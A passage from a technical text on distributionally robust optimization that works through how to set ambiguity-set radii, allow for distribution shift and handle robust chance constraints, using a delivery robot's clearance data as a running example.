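An analyst can also keep the radius fixed and let the confidence grow with the sample size $N$. Van Parys and co-workers required the probability of underestimating the loss to fall like $e^{-rN}$. They found, as Kuhn and colleagues report, that among all bounds that achieve this rate, the worst case over a reversed KL ball of radius $r$ is the least conservative as $N$ grows. This is one of the few arguments for a particular shape of ambiguity set that isn't based on convenience. It uses Sanov's theorem,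 by which the probability of drawing a misleading record falls exponentially at a rate set by the record's KL divergence from the truth.

With a radius of 0.01, the robot's upper probability of contact is 1.0% after 1,000 clean runs. By Chernoff's inequality, the chance that the method gives a false bound is at most $e^{-10}$, about 1 in 22,000. After a million clean runs, the bound is still 1.0%, although the chance of error is far smaller than necessary.

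That may be acceptable to a regulator who wants near-certainty about a modest limit, but it doesn't suit a developer who hopes that further testing will lower the bound. Kuhn and colleagues describe a fix by Bennouna and Van Parys, who let the chance of error fall more slowly than exponentially so that the radius can shrink to zero. Kuhn and colleagues also report that Sutter and co-workers proved similar optimality results for some dependent data, including Markov processes.

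### Cross-validation and the bootstrap

Because the theoretical radii are often too large or contain unknown constants, practitioners usually tune the radius instead. In cross-validation, the analyst divides the runs into, say, five parts, finds the best decision for each candidate radius using four of them, and measures that decision's loss on the fifth. The analyst then chooses the radius with the lowest average loss.

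This procedure selects a radius for the quality of the resulting decisions, without checking coverage. None of the robot's runs ended in contact, so every held-out part has a contact loss of zero, and a radius of zero does as well as any other. Even with informative losses, the data may not distinguish between radii. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Guo, 2026) compared seven candidate radii in 100 newsvendor settings, and all seven led to the same order quantity every time. When demand has an unlimited range, a larger radius adds the same amount to the newsvendor's worst-case cost for every order quantity, so the best order doesn't change.

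The engineers can restore a guarantee by reserving some runs for a final test. If they use 500 runs to tune the radius and fix the decision, then see no contact in 500 fresh runs, the binomial upper bound on the probability of contact is 0.60% at 95% confidence. This bound is valid however they chose the radius, because it comes entirely from the fresh runs.

The bootstrap estimates sampling error by drawing new samples from the recorded runs, with repeats allowed. For the robot, one would draw many samples of 1,000 runs and compute the Wasserstein distance of each from the original record. About 95% of these distances are below 21 mm. Using that as the ball's radius lowers the bound on contact from 8.2% to just under 5%, because the bootstrap accounts for the fact that 95% of the runs were at the cap, so the sampling error was probably small.

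A bootstrap sample can contain only outcomes that already occurred. If the analyst used the method to estimate the collision rate, every sample would contain zero collisions, and the apparent upper limit would be zero. In several dimensions, resampling the same points also underestimates how far the record is from a continuous distribution. In Guo's test with five-asset portfolios, the bootstrap balls contained the true distribution in none of 4,000 cases. Guo had to approximate the distances, and the average error was about 25% in a small check. An error of that size is unlikely to explain the result.

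A bootstrap method can have a finite-sample guarantee if its radius also covers the error from resampling. Summers and Kamgarpour (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Bootstrap Optimization*, proved such a guarantee for decisions that depend on regression estimates. Their radius adds three error terms, whose constants are hard to compute. They concede that the total can be much larger than necessary and recommend treating the radius as a tuning parameter in practice, which gives up the guarantee.

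Summers and Kamgarpour's numerical example shows why tuning the radius is still attractive. The limit in the problem was 1, and in one unlucky data set, the decision based on treating the estimates as exact exceeded it by more than 150. Larger radii, up to 0.05, reduced both the violation and the objective value. But they knew the data set was unlucky only because they had set the true parameters themselves.

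### Learned radii

The most recent proposals use a model to predict the radius, and often the centre of the ball too. The coverage guarantee holds for any centre, not just the empirical distribution, if the radius is at least the distance from that centre to the true distribution with probability $1-\eta$. A good forecasting model could therefore allow a smaller ball.

It is difficult to show that the predicted radius is large enough. *Residuals-based distributionally robust optimization with covariate information* (2020) centres the ball on a regression forecast and enlarges the radius to cover the regression error. The paper describes the resulting formula as one that "involves unknown constants and is often conservative in practice". *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) first corrects the forecast with calibration data. Its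 radius has one part to cover the error that remains after the correction and another to cover the error from replacing the forecast with a finite number of scenarios. Both parts shrink with more calibration data and scenarios, but an analyst has to bound them to get a numerical radius.

Guo instead sets the margin with split conformal calibration. The method needs similar tasks whose true distributions are known, such as simulated streets. The analyst fits a model that predicts the radius, then applies it to $T$ calibration tasks not used in the fitting. For each task, the shortfall is the required radius minus the predicted radius. The analyst sorts the shortfalls, takes the one in position $\lceil (T+1)(1-\eta)\rceil$, and adds it to the prediction for the new task.

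If the new task is exchangeable with the calibration tasks, meaning that any order of the tasks is equally probable, its shortfall is equally likely to take any rank among the $T+1$. The new task's shortfall is therefore no larger than the chosen one with probability at least $1-\eta$. Reaching 95% confidence takes at least 19 calibration tasks. Guo had only 12 in a study of real portfolios, so the formula required the 13th smallest shortfall, which made the radius infinite.

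Guo's newsvendor experiment used 25,000 test tasks with five kinds of demand and between 20 and 500 observations each. The target was 95%.

| Method | Sets containing the truth | Average radius | Average excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap, centred on the data | 91.1% | 6.5 | 0.68 |
| Learned radius, uncorrected | 95.6% | 10.0 | 1.22 |
| Learned radius, conformal | 95.5% | 10.0 | 1.22 |
| Fixed radius | 99.1% | 26.6 | 1.22 |

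The conformal sets met the target with a much smaller radius than the fixed rule, but the uncorrected radius had already met it. In the portfolio test, however, the correction raised coverage from 80.9% to 95.3% by the approximate measure. The bootstrap led to cheaper newsvendor decisions despite its lower coverage, because the learned methods used as their centre a fitted model that produced worse orders.

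The 95% is also an average over tasks, so coverage can be lower for the people on a particular street. For individual combinations of demand and sample size, the conformal sets contained the truth between 84.4% and 98.3% of the time. When Guo deliberately used a wrong forecasting model in another experiment, their coverage fell to 19.4%, compared with 68.9% for conformal sets centred on the data. Both figures again rely on approximate distances.

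For the robot, the calibration tasks would have to be streets where the engineers know the true distribution of clearances, which in practice means simulated streets. The conformal guarantee would then depend on the real street being exchangeable with the simulated ones, and the engineers can't establish that from the 1,000 clean runs.

Guo also proves that the smallest radius that makes the bound on a particular loss reliable is never larger than the smallest radius that covers the whole distribution, and can be much smaller. On the robot's data, a ball of radius 0.6 mm gives a contact bound of 0.30%, the same as the binomial calculation. That ball is far too small to cover the true distribution reliably, so the 0.30% is trustworthy only because the binomial calculation supports it independently.

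## Setting the radius to cover changes after deployment

The sampling radius covers the gap between the 1,000 test runs and the distribution $P_0$ that produced them. After deployment, the robot may face a different distribution, $P'$, and we can't determine from the test data how far $P'$ is from $P_0$. Suppose two towns were alike during testing. One then stays the same, while in the other a school opens on the robot's route and children start running up to the robot. No one could tell from the test records which town would change.

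*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* states that, without any information about the shift, reliable learning under arbitrary shifts is impossible in most cases. Real systems do get worse when conditions differ. In *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022) give the example of a sepsis prediction model used by hundreds of hospitals, which later research found to perform "substantially worse" than its vendor claimed. The analyst therefore has to assume some limit on the shift, and should be able to defend it with evidence from outside the test record.

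### Adding a shift allowance

Wasserstein distances obey the triangle inequality, so the distance from the test record $\hat P$ to $P'$ is at most the distance from $\hat P$ to $P_0$ plus the distance from $P_0$ to $P'$. Let $\theta_N$ be a sampling radius with coverage $1-\eta$, and let $\rho$ be the shift allowance, the largest distance that the analyst allows between $P_0$ and $P'$. If $W_1(P', P_0) \le \rho$, then

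$$\Pr\left(W_1(P',\hat P) \le \theta_N + \rho\right) \ge 1-\eta.$$

A ball of radius $\theta_N + \rho$ around the test data then bounds the expected loss after deployment, for every decision at once, with confidence $1-\eta$. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization with Heterogeneous Data Sources* (Rychener, Esteban-Pérez and colleagues, 2024) proves this for any number of data sources. Its example is a retailer who enters a new country with sales data only from other countries. Each source gets its own ball, and the true distribution lies in the intersection of the balls unless the sampling error is too large for at least one source. The chances of such an error add up across the sources.

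The $1-\eta$ accounts only for random variation in the test sample, not for the chance that the shift exceeds $\rho$. An analyst who is willing to put a probability on the shift staying within $\rho$ can combine it with $1-\eta$, as Rychener and colleagues do with a prior distribution over the shift. If the sampling radius has 95% coverage and the analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that the shift exceeds $\rho$, the overall confidence is at least 85%.

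For the robot, the sampling radius of 0.086 m gives an upper probability of contact of 8.2%, and each extra centimetre of allowance adds half a percentage point. A ramp gives a tighter bound for small shifts if the analyst chose it before the tests. With 95% confidence, the ramp that falls from 1 at contact to 0 at 0.5 m has a true average of at most 2.0%, and a shift of $\rho$ metres can raise that average by at most $\rho/0.5$.

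| Shift allowance | Ball around the test data | Ramp chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.2% | 2.0% |
| 0.002 m | 8.3% | 2.4% |
| 0.01 m | 8.7% | 4.0% |
| 0.05 m | 10.7% | 12.0% |

Sampling error accounts for most of the figures in the middle column. In the last column, the shift soon dominates because the ramp is steep, so an analyst who expects a large shift should choose a wider ramp.

KL radii don't add up in this way. Changing the probability of an event from 10% to 25% takes 0.09 nats, and changing it from 25% to 50% takes 0.14, but going straight from 10% to 50% takes 0.51. The analyst can instead first use the binomial limit, which puts the robot's true contact rate at 0.30% or less, and then put a KL ball of radius 0.01 around a distribution with a rate of 0.30%. The upper probability of contact in that ball is 1.4%. This works even though no test run ended in contact, because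 the ball for the shift is centred on the true distribution rather than the test record.

#### Test data that age

If conditions drift steadily, older runs are less relevant than recent ones. *Don't Look Back in Anger* (Keehan, Anderson and Wiesemann, 2025) lets the analyst weight each observation and assume a limit on how far the distribution has moved since it was recorded. The radius must then cover the weighted average of those limits plus a sampling error, which depends on the effective number of observations, $1/\sum_t w_t^2$ for weights $w_t$ that sum to 1.

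Suppose the robot made ten runs a day for 100 days, and the distribution of clearances moves by at most 1 mm a day. With equal weights, the average drift is at most 50.5 mm. Using only the last 20 days reduces this limit to 10.5 mm but leaves 200 of the 1,000 runs. Weights that decline linearly to zero over the last 30 days give a similar limit, 10.7 mm, with an effective sample size of 229 runs. Keehan and colleagues prove that this triangular weighting is optimal for their type-1 bound when the drift is linear, and find that it performs better than time windows and exponential smoothing across a wide range of settings.

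They treat the limits on drift as known, but suggest tuning them in practice by how well the resulting decisions perform. This is reasonable for a newsvendor who sees demand every day. It can't work for a collision that has never occurred, because every setting would perform equally well.

### The largest tolerable shift

The analyst can also fix the tolerance and find the largest shift at which the bound still meets it. Namkoong and colleagues argue that engineers can more easily name an acceptable loss than a plausible KL radius, and *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) agrees. Namkoong and colleagues compare the method to sensitivity analysis in medicine. The finding that smoking causes lung cancer was credible partly because a hidden factor, such as an unrecorded hormone, would have needed an unrealistically strong effect to explain it away.

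If we set the robot's tolerance at 1% and ignore sampling error for now, a type-1 ball allows an average movement of only 0.002 m, which is just enough to turn the ten closest runs into contacts. A type-infinity ball allows every run to move by any distance under 0.5 m, which is enough to turn the ten closest runs into contacts but leaves the next 40 just short.

The two limits differ by a factor of 250 because the type-1 ball allows the whole movement budget to go to the ten runs closest to contact. Nearly all the movement that the type-infinity ball permits is harmless, since the other 990 runs can't reach contact even when moved as far as the ball allows.

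The type-1 limit of 2 mm would be very hard to defend. The type-1 distance between two distributions of clearance is at least the difference between their means, so if the mean is 3 cm lower on market days, the distance is at least 15 times the limit. The tests also couldn't detect a change of 2 mm, because the sampling error in the mean is about 1.8 cm.

The type-infinity limit is easier to defend only for changes with a physical maximum, such as a bumper that sticks out 10 cm further, and not for a failure to detect someone.

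Sampling error changes both answers. The type-1 sampling radius is far above 0.002 m, which leaves no room to cover a shift. For type infinity, contact after a shift of up to $r$ requires an original clearance of $r$ or less. If the engineers chose $r = 0.15$ m before the tests, no run would have a clearance that small, and the binomial limit of 0.30% would also cover contact in use. With $r$ just under 0.5 m, the ten runs at 0.2 m count as possible contacts, and the 95% limit rises to about 1.7%, which no longer meets the tolerance.

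#### Reweighting as well as moving

For a KL ball, the smallest shift that raises the expected loss to a threshold $y$ is

$$\inf_Q\left\{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) : \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(Z)] \ge y\right\} = \sup_{\lambda \ge 0}\left\{\lambda y - \ln \mathbb{E}_P[e^{\lambda \ell(Z)}]\right\},$$

as long as $y$ lies between the nominal expected loss and the largest loss that $P$ allows. For the simulator with a 0.1% contact rate, reaching 1% takes 0.014 nats. Data from such a shift would typically favour it over the simulator by 20 to 1 after about 210 runs, so an operator could hope to notice it early. Around the raw test data the measure is infinite for contact, so it says nothing about the danger there.

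Namkoong and colleagues also show that this measure is hard to estimate when the threshold is high. If losses follow an exponential distribution and the threshold is four times the mean, the error shrinks roughly like $n^{-1/4}$ with $n$ observations, so halving it takes about 16 times as much data. No estimator can avoid this in general. The measure can still distinguish systems that look the same on average. In one example, two models trained on 2015 data to predict who uses healthcare were almost equally accurate that year, but their accuracy diverged sharply in later years.

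*Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) combines movement and reweighting, and penalises each separately. For a 0–1 loss, its measure depends on the distance from each data point to the nearest failure. If the robot's tolerance were 2%, movement alone would have to turn the ten closest runs and ten of the runs at 0.5 m into contacts, an average movement of 7 mm. If the ten closest runs also became twice as common, an average movement of 4 mm and 0.004 nats of reweighting would be enough. Busier streets could well cause both changes together, but the analyst has to decide how many nats are equivalent to a millimetre.

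### When a share of cases can be anything

The other common model of shift is contamination, in which a share $\varepsilon$ of cases can be anything. If the tests never produced a particular harm, then ignoring sampling error, its upper probability is just the $\varepsilon$ that the analyst assumed.

The calculation is still useful for dividing up a tolerance. Suppose clearances may fall by up to 0.15 m in ordinary runs, and a share $\varepsilon$ of runs may go wrong in any way. With the 0.30% limit for ordinary runs, the upper probability of contact is $(1-\varepsilon)\times 0.30\% + \varepsilon$. To stay within 1%, $\varepsilon$ can be at most 0.70%, or about one run in 142. An operator can work toward this limit by recording how often the robot meets snow, roadworks or dense crowds that it was never tested in, and withdrawing the robot when it does. A detection fault that leaves no trace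 in the log would need separate tests.

Contamination alone doesn't cover a small change that affects every run. If all clearances fell by 5 cm, none of the recorded values would occur again, and the contamination set would include the new distribution only at $\varepsilon = 1$. The calculation above therefore also includes the 0.15 m.

#### A learned limit for unbounded losses

When the loss has no upper limit, any positive $\varepsilon$ makes the worst-case expected loss infinite. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues learn a bounded region, the bulk set $B$, which holds most of the original distribution. They allow arbitrary contamination inside $B$ and deal with the rest separately.

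The analyst first splits the data and uses one part to choose a score for how unusual an outcome is, such as its distance from the mean in fitted standard deviations. The second part, with $m$ observations, is used to set the cut-off. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality again limits the error in the recorded shares, with confidence $1-\delta$, to $t = \sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2m)}$. The analyst picks the smallest cut-off for which the recorded share of observations at or below it is at least $1-\gamma+t$. The bulk set then holds at least $1-\gamma$ of the original distribution, with confidence $1-\delta$. This requires $\gamma \ge t$, so leaving out no more than 5% at 95% confidence takes at least 738 observations in the second part.

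Inside the bulk set, the usual contamination formula gives a worst-case expected loss of

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}_{P_B}[\ell(Z)] + \varepsilon\sup_{z\in B}\ell(z),$$

where $P_B$ is the nominal distribution restricted to $B$. The second term is finite for any loss that is bounded on $B$, and for common losses Chen and colleagues give it in closed form. Their method chooses the decision that minimizes this sum.

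A bound on the full expected loss needs a further term for outcomes outside $B$. If $\kappa$ is the share of the contaminating cases that fall outside, the term is

$$\left(\mathbb{E}_{P'}[\ell(Z)^p]\right)^{1/p}\left((1-\varepsilon)\gamma + \varepsilon\kappa\right)^{1-1/p}$$

for some $p > 1$. With $p = 2$, $\gamma = 5\%$, $\varepsilon = 1\%$ and all the contamination inside $B$, this comes to 22% of the root-mean-square loss in use. The full bound also raises $\varepsilon$ inside $B$ to cover errors in the nominal distribution. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the analyst can't usually observe the contamination level or the moment in use from training data. The theorem therefore explains where losses can come from, but doesn't produce a number for a safety case unless someone assumes those values.

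The method isn't suited to a harm like the robot's contact. If the bulk set excludes contact, the formula for the inside gives zero, and the tail argument bounds the probability of contact only by the total probability outside the set. With $\gamma = 5\%$, that guarantee is much weaker than the simple contamination bound.

#### Three experiments

Chen and colleagues tested the method on decisions and predictions. One test was a newsvendor problem with five products and heavy-tailed demand, where 0%, 10% or 20% of the test cases came from sudden spikes. When spikes made up 10% or 20% of the test cases, the method gave the best trade-off between the mean and variance of cost. Without spikes, a large $\varepsilon$ made it too cautious, but at its best setting it performed about as well as the best of the other methods. It took 1.3 seconds on average, compared with 1.7 to 3.6 seconds for methods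 based on KL divergence and 23.5 seconds for a Wasserstein method that resists outliers.

The second experiment trained models to predict Californian house prices using the eastern half of the data, then tested them on the westernmost 20%, leaving a gap between the two regions. The proposed method had an average error of about $107,000, compared with $123,000 for a Wasserstein method and $127,000 for ordinary training. Over the worst 2% of predictions, the average errors were $239,000, $265,000 and $277,000, respectively.

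The third used CivilComments, a set of online comments to be classified as toxic or not. Chen and colleagues added contamination to an existing method that guards against changes in the mix of groups. This raised accuracy for the worst of 16 combinations of identity and label from 45.6% to 51.6%, which was the best result but only slightly above the 50% expected from random guessing. Mean accuracy rose from 77.0% to 82.8%. Ordinary training had a higher mean, 89.1%, but only 2.2% accuracy in the worst group.

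These results suggest that the method makes predictions and decisions more robust to shift, but they don't show whether a stated bound held. Chen and colleagues also chose $\varepsilon$ by validation in the two experiments with real data. For house prices, they held out geographical blocks within the eastern region, which helps only if differences within the east resemble the difference between east and west.

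### Learning the shift from past environments

Data from several places can show how much conditions have varied so far, and the ranking argument behind Guo's conformal method gives one way to use them. Suppose the engineers know how far the distribution of clearances in each of 19 other cities is from the one at the test site, and they use the largest of these distances as the shift allowance. If the next city is exchangeable with those 19, its distance is within the allowance with probability at least 95%. With only four cities, the guaranteed probability falls to 80%. If the distances are estimated from data, the allowance also needs a margin for sampling error. The cities are not exchangeable if a company starts in its easiest ones and then expands into harder ones.

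Credal learning theory (Caprio and co-workers, 2024) uses a credal set that contains every environment the analyst considers plausible. *Structured Credal Learning* (Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2026) summarizes its main guarantee. With high probability, a model trained in one environment has an expected loss in any other that is at most the best achievable loss in the first, plus a statistical error, plus the diameter of the set, which is the largest total variation distance between two members. A diameter of 0.1 adds ten percentage points to the bound, which is a large addition when the harm is rare.

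Venkatesh and colleagues build the set from observed parts. They pair each environment, meaning a distribution of inputs, with each labeller, meaning a rule or person that assigns outcomes to inputs, and include all mixtures of the pairs. If $\eta_X$ is the largest distance between two environments and $\eta_L$ is the largest average disagreement between two labellers in any environment, then

$$\max\{\eta_X, \eta_L\} \le \text{diameter} \le \eta_X + \eta_L.$$

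How often labellers disagree depends on the environment. Suppose two doctors disagree about every patient with a certain condition and agree about everyone else. They would disagree about 5% of patients in a hospital where 5% have the condition, and about 50% in a hospital where half have it. A developer with data from only the first hospital would badly underestimate the disagreement in the second. With a single environment, the diameter equals the largest disagreement rate between any two labellers, which the developer can measure by having them label the same cases.

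The set needs no radius, and its worst-case expected loss is the largest among the pairs. For the robot, this would mean testing in several districts and using the highest contact rate found, with an allowance for sampling error. This assumes that any new district is a mixture of the tested ones. If none of them had trams, a district with trams lies outside the set, even if it differs in no other way.

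An analyst who adds data from other environments still needs an assumption about how much those environments differ from the target. Rychener and colleagues consider an analyst who has a few observations from the target environment, many from other environments, and no information about the differences. If the analyst sets each ball's radius from the measured distance between the samples, the balls around the other sources all contain the ball around the target data, so the extra data don't tighten the bound. The extra data help once the analyst has a limit on the differences or a prior belief about them.

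### Is the radius arbitrary?

Venkatesh and colleagues criticize ordinary ambiguity sets because the radius is not derived from the data and the worst-case distributions are often hard to interpret. Namkoong and colleagues call choosing a plausible size one of the biggest challenges in using these methods. Choosing the radius is a serious problem for harm bounds, because a developer who needs a bound of 1% can often find a radius that gives it.

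The best reply is that every claim about future performance depends on a number like this. A developer who applies the binomial limit of 0.30% to next year's deliveries has set the shift allowance to zero, which is harder to defend than most positive values. If the developer states the allowance, a regulator can challenge it, for example by comparing it with the difference between two cities where the robot already works.

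This reply doesn't justify any particular radius, so the developer should publish the bound for a range of them. *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) treats the radius as a sensitivity parameter. For a continuous outcome, the radius equals the largest change in the mean that the ball allows, so readers can judge the assumption in the outcome's own units.

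Computing the bound for a range of radii also shows how much it changes if the assumption is slightly wrong. With the ball around the robot's test data, a shift 1 cm larger than the allowance raises the upper probability of contact by half a percentage point. With a type-infinity ball and no allowance for sampling error, increasing the radius from just under 0.5 m to exactly 0.5 m raises that probability from 1% to 5%. A developer who relies on the type-infinity figure needs much stronger evidence that the shift won't exceed the limit.

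A ball may not be the best tool if the analyst knows something about the direction of the shift. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* compares it with robust satisficing, which sets a target for the expected loss and limits how fast the loss may rise above that target as the distribution moves away from the nominal one. Satisficing can do better when the analyst knows the direction of the shift but has greatly underestimated its size, for example when demand is sure to rise by an unknown amount. The ball does better when the analyst knows the size of the shift but not its direction.

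## Choosing actions under a limit on the probability of violation

Besides judging a finished system, an operator has to choose how fast a robot drives, what it carries and when it stops. A chance constraint requires the probability of violating a condition to stay below a stated level $\varepsilon$. The distributionally robust version requires this under every distribution in the ambiguity set, and the operator looks for the cheapest action that meets it:

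$$\min_x\; c(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sup_{Q\in\mathcal P} Q\bigl(Z\in A(x)\bigr)\le\varepsilon.$$

Here $c(x)$ is the cost of action $x$, and $A(x)$ is the set of outcomes that would be harmful if the operator chose $x$.

Suppose the operator wants to give the delivery robot a wider parcel box, which sticks out by $x$ metres. If people keep walking where they walked before, a run ends in contact whenever the clearance without the box would have been $x$ or less. The operator wants the largest overhang that keeps the probability of contact within 5%. If the test frequencies are treated as the true probabilities, any overhang below 0.5 m meets this limit, because at most the ten runs at 0.2 m would end in contact. But with an overhang of 0.49 m, the box would miss people by just 1 cm in another 40 runs.

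### The average distance to harm

For a type-1 Wasserstein ball around $N$ runs, the constraint holds exactly when moving the closest share $\varepsilon$ of the runs to harm would cost at least $\theta$. Xie (2020), in *On Distributionally Robust Chance Constrained Programs with Wasserstein Distance*, derives this rule from the dual, in a form that also suits optimization software. Let $d_i(x)$ be the distance from run $i$ to the nearest outcome that is harmful under action $x$. The upper probability is at most $\varepsilon$ exactly when some $\lambda \ge 0$ satisfies

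$$\lambda\theta + \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \max\bigl(0,\,1-\lambda d_i(x)\bigr) \le \varepsilon.$$

This $\lambda$ can't be zero, because the left-hand side would then be 1. Dividing by $\lambda\varepsilon$ and writing $\gamma = 1/\lambda$ gives

$$\frac{\theta}{\varepsilon} \le \gamma - \frac{1}{\varepsilon N}\sum_{i=1}^N \max\bigl(0,\,\gamma-d_i(x)\bigr).$$

The right-hand side grows with $\gamma$ as long as fewer than $\varepsilon N$ runs are closer to harm than $\gamma$. At its peak, it equals the average distance to harm over the closest share $\varepsilon$ of the runs. With the runs sorted from closest to furthest, the constraint is therefore

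$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon N}\sum_{i=1}^{\varepsilon N} d_i(x) \ge \frac{\theta}{\varepsilon}.$$

In words, the average distance to harm over the closest share $\varepsilon$ of cases must be at least $\theta/\varepsilon$.

Without the box, the robot's upper probability of contact at a radius of 0.01 m was 2.6%, so the two sides should be equal at $\varepsilon = 2.6\%$. The closest 26 runs are 10 at 0.2 m and 16 at 0.5 m, so their average distance is $10/26 = 0.385$ m. The other side is $0.01/0.026$, which is also 0.385 m.

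With a limit of 5%, the closest 50 runs must be at least $0.01/0.05 = 0.2$ m from contact on average. An overhang of 0.25 m just meets this, because the ten closest runs are contacts, at distance zero, and the other 40 are each 0.25 m away. The robust constraint allows half the overhang that the raw data seemed to allow.

Under this rule, some limits are too strict for any design to meet. The robot's clearance never exceeds 2 m, so no design can pass if $\theta/\varepsilon$ is more than 2 m. At a radius of 0.086 m, which covers the sampling error in the whole distribution, even a robot that kept 2 m away from everyone in every test couldn't meet a limit below 4.3%. The 0.01 m radius used for the box is therefore only an illustration. At 0.086 m, the robot would fail the 5% limit even without a box.

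### A stricter limit for a KL ball

For a KL ball, the robust constraint is an ordinary chance constraint with a stricter limit, a result that Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann credit to Hu and Hong. To find this limit, the operator sets the upper probability in the KL ball's equation for a harm event to $\varepsilon$ and solves for the nominal probability. At a radius of 0.01, a limit of 1% becomes about 0.16%, and a limit of 5% becomes about 2.5%. Software for ordinary chance constraints can then solve the robust problem using the new limit. However, an engineer needs more simulated runs to show that the stricter limit is met. Showing with 95% confidence that a simulator's contact probability is at most 1% takes 299 runs without a contact, while showing that it is at most 0.16% takes about 1,900.

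When this KL ball is centred on the test data, the parcel box can have any overhang below 0.5 m. The nominal probability of contact is then 1%, well below 2.5%, and the 40 runs that come within a centimetre of contact don't affect the result. This limit is suitable for an operator who fears that narrow passages will become more common. If people might instead walk a few centimetres closer to the robot, the Wasserstein limit of 0.25 m is more suitable.

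### Deciding which runs to give up

The overhang was easy to find by hand because widening the box never changes the order of the runs. When an action affects several measurements or several safety conditions, the runs closest to harm under one action may not be the closest under another. The solver then has to choose which runs to let end in harm while keeping the rest far enough from it. There are about $10^{85}$ ways to choose 50 runs out of 1,000. Problems with ordinary chance constraints are already NP-hard, and the robust version includes them as the case of radius zero.

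Xie and Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann independently wrote the exact problem as a mixed-integer program, in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Let $m_i(x)$ be the margin of run $i$, which equals its distance to harm if the run is safe and is negative if it is already harmful. For the box, the margin is the recorded clearance minus $x$. The program looks for an action $x$, a number $\gamma$, a shortfall $s_i \ge 0$ for each run and a variable $q_i$ that is 0 or 1, such that

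$$\varepsilon N\gamma - \sum_{i=1}^N s_i \ge \theta N,$$

$$m_i(x) + Mq_i \ge \gamma - s_i, \qquad M(1-q_i) \ge \gamma - s_i \quad\text{for every run } i.$$

The constant $M$ is large enough to switch a condition off. If $q_i = 0$, the margin of run $i$ plus its shortfall must reach $\gamma$. If $q_i = 1$, the margin no longer matters, but the shortfall must be at least $\gamma$, which uses up part of the allowance in the first line. For the box at 0.25 m, the solver sets $q_i = 1$ for the ten runs at 0.2 m.

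The ordinary chance constraint also needs one yes-or-no variable per run, so robustness adds no such variables, and it can make the problem easier to solve. Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann tested a shipping problem with five factories and up to 50 distribution centres, where the plan had to meet demand everywhere with 90% probability. With 50 centres and 100 demand records, the ordinary problem took a median of 1,293 seconds. The solver usually failed to finish the robust problem within an hour at the smallest of ten radii, but took between 5 and 20 seconds at the other nine. A larger radius leaves fewer combinations of records for which the plan is allowed to miss demand.

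They also tested the plans on new data, using 20 centres and between 100 and 1,000 records. With fewer than 800 records, the ordinary plans far exceeded the 10% limit. The robust plans stayed close to it and typically cost less than 2% more. They set the radius by cross-validation, so the robust plans' closeness to the limit was an experimental result and not a guarantee.

### Two safe shortcuts and their cost

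When there are thousands of runs, the exact program can take too long to solve. The usual approximations accept only actions that satisfy the robust constraint, but they may also reject some actions that satisfy it.

One shortcut replaces the limit on the probability of harm with a CVaR condition, which requires the average margin over the worst share $\varepsilon$ of cases to be nonnegative. This ensures that at most a share $\varepsilon$ of cases have a negative margin. The Wasserstein rule stays the same, except that a run already in harm counts with its negative margin instead of zero. Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann describe the difference as fictitious profits from transport, as if runs already deep in the harm region added to the adversary's transport budget.

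For the parcel box, the average clearance over the closest 50 runs is 0.44 m and the required distance is 0.2 m, so the CVaR version allows an overhang of 0.24 m. The exact limit is 0.25 m. The gap is wider with a radius of 1 mm, where the CVaR version allows 0.42 m and the exact limit is 0.475 m.

The CVaR version is exact if the best action leaves every recorded run safe, or if $\varepsilon$ is no larger than $1/N$. For example, a limit of 1 in 1,000 meets the second condition when there are 1,000 runs or fewer. In *On Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*, Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2022) also show why better convex approximations are hard to find. They consider replacing each distance with the margin times a factor between 0 and 1. If every run has the same factor, the best choice is 1, which gives the CVaR version. Choosing a separate factor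 for each run can recover the exact answer, but finding those factors is NP-hard.

The shortcut can reject actions that meet the limit when failures are rare but severe. Suppose an action has a margin of −0.5 m in 0.8% of cases and 0.5 m in the rest, and the limit on the probability of violation is 1%. The average margin in the worst 1% of cases is −0.3 m, so the CVaR constraint rejects the action even though it meets the limit. An operator who cares about the severity of harm may still prefer the CVaR constraint, because it accounts for how far a run goes into the harm region, which a chance constraint ignores.

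The other shortcut, the Bonferroni approximation, handles several conditions at once by splitting the limit into parts that add up to $\varepsilon$ and imposing one part on each condition. It can be too strict because it lets the adversary use the whole movement budget against each condition separately. In the earlier example where the robot could also tip over, with tilt in radians and a radius of 0.01, the upper probability is 2.6% for contact alone and 6.6% for tipping over alone. These add up to 9.2%, but the upper probability of either harm is 7.0%. The robot would therefore meet a joint limit of 8% but fail the Bonferroni test.

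The Bonferroni approximation can also reject an action that meets the limit when conditions fail together. If two conditions always fail in the same 0.8% of cases, the probability that at least one fails is 0.8%, which is within a 1% limit. But the approximation splits the 1% between the conditions, so at least one of them is allowed 0.5% or less, and the action is rejected.

For Wasserstein balls, neither shortcut is always better. Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann construct problems where one finds the best action and the other finds none, and problems where the reverse is true. If instead the mean and covariance are known, the worst-case CVaR version is exact when the analyst weights the conditions correctly, but finding those weights is itself a hard problem.

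### Recovering what the CVaR version gives away

Wang, Jiang and Shen (2026), in *On Sequential Convex Approximations of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Chance Constrained Programs*, start from the CVaR version and remove its excess caution in steps. Write $g = -m$ for the violation, which is positive when a run is in harm. They prove that its CVaR splits exactly into two parts:

$$\operatorname{CVaR}_\varepsilon[g] = \operatorname{CVaR}_\varepsilon[\min(g,0)] + \operatorname{CVaR}_\varepsilon[\max(g,0)].$$

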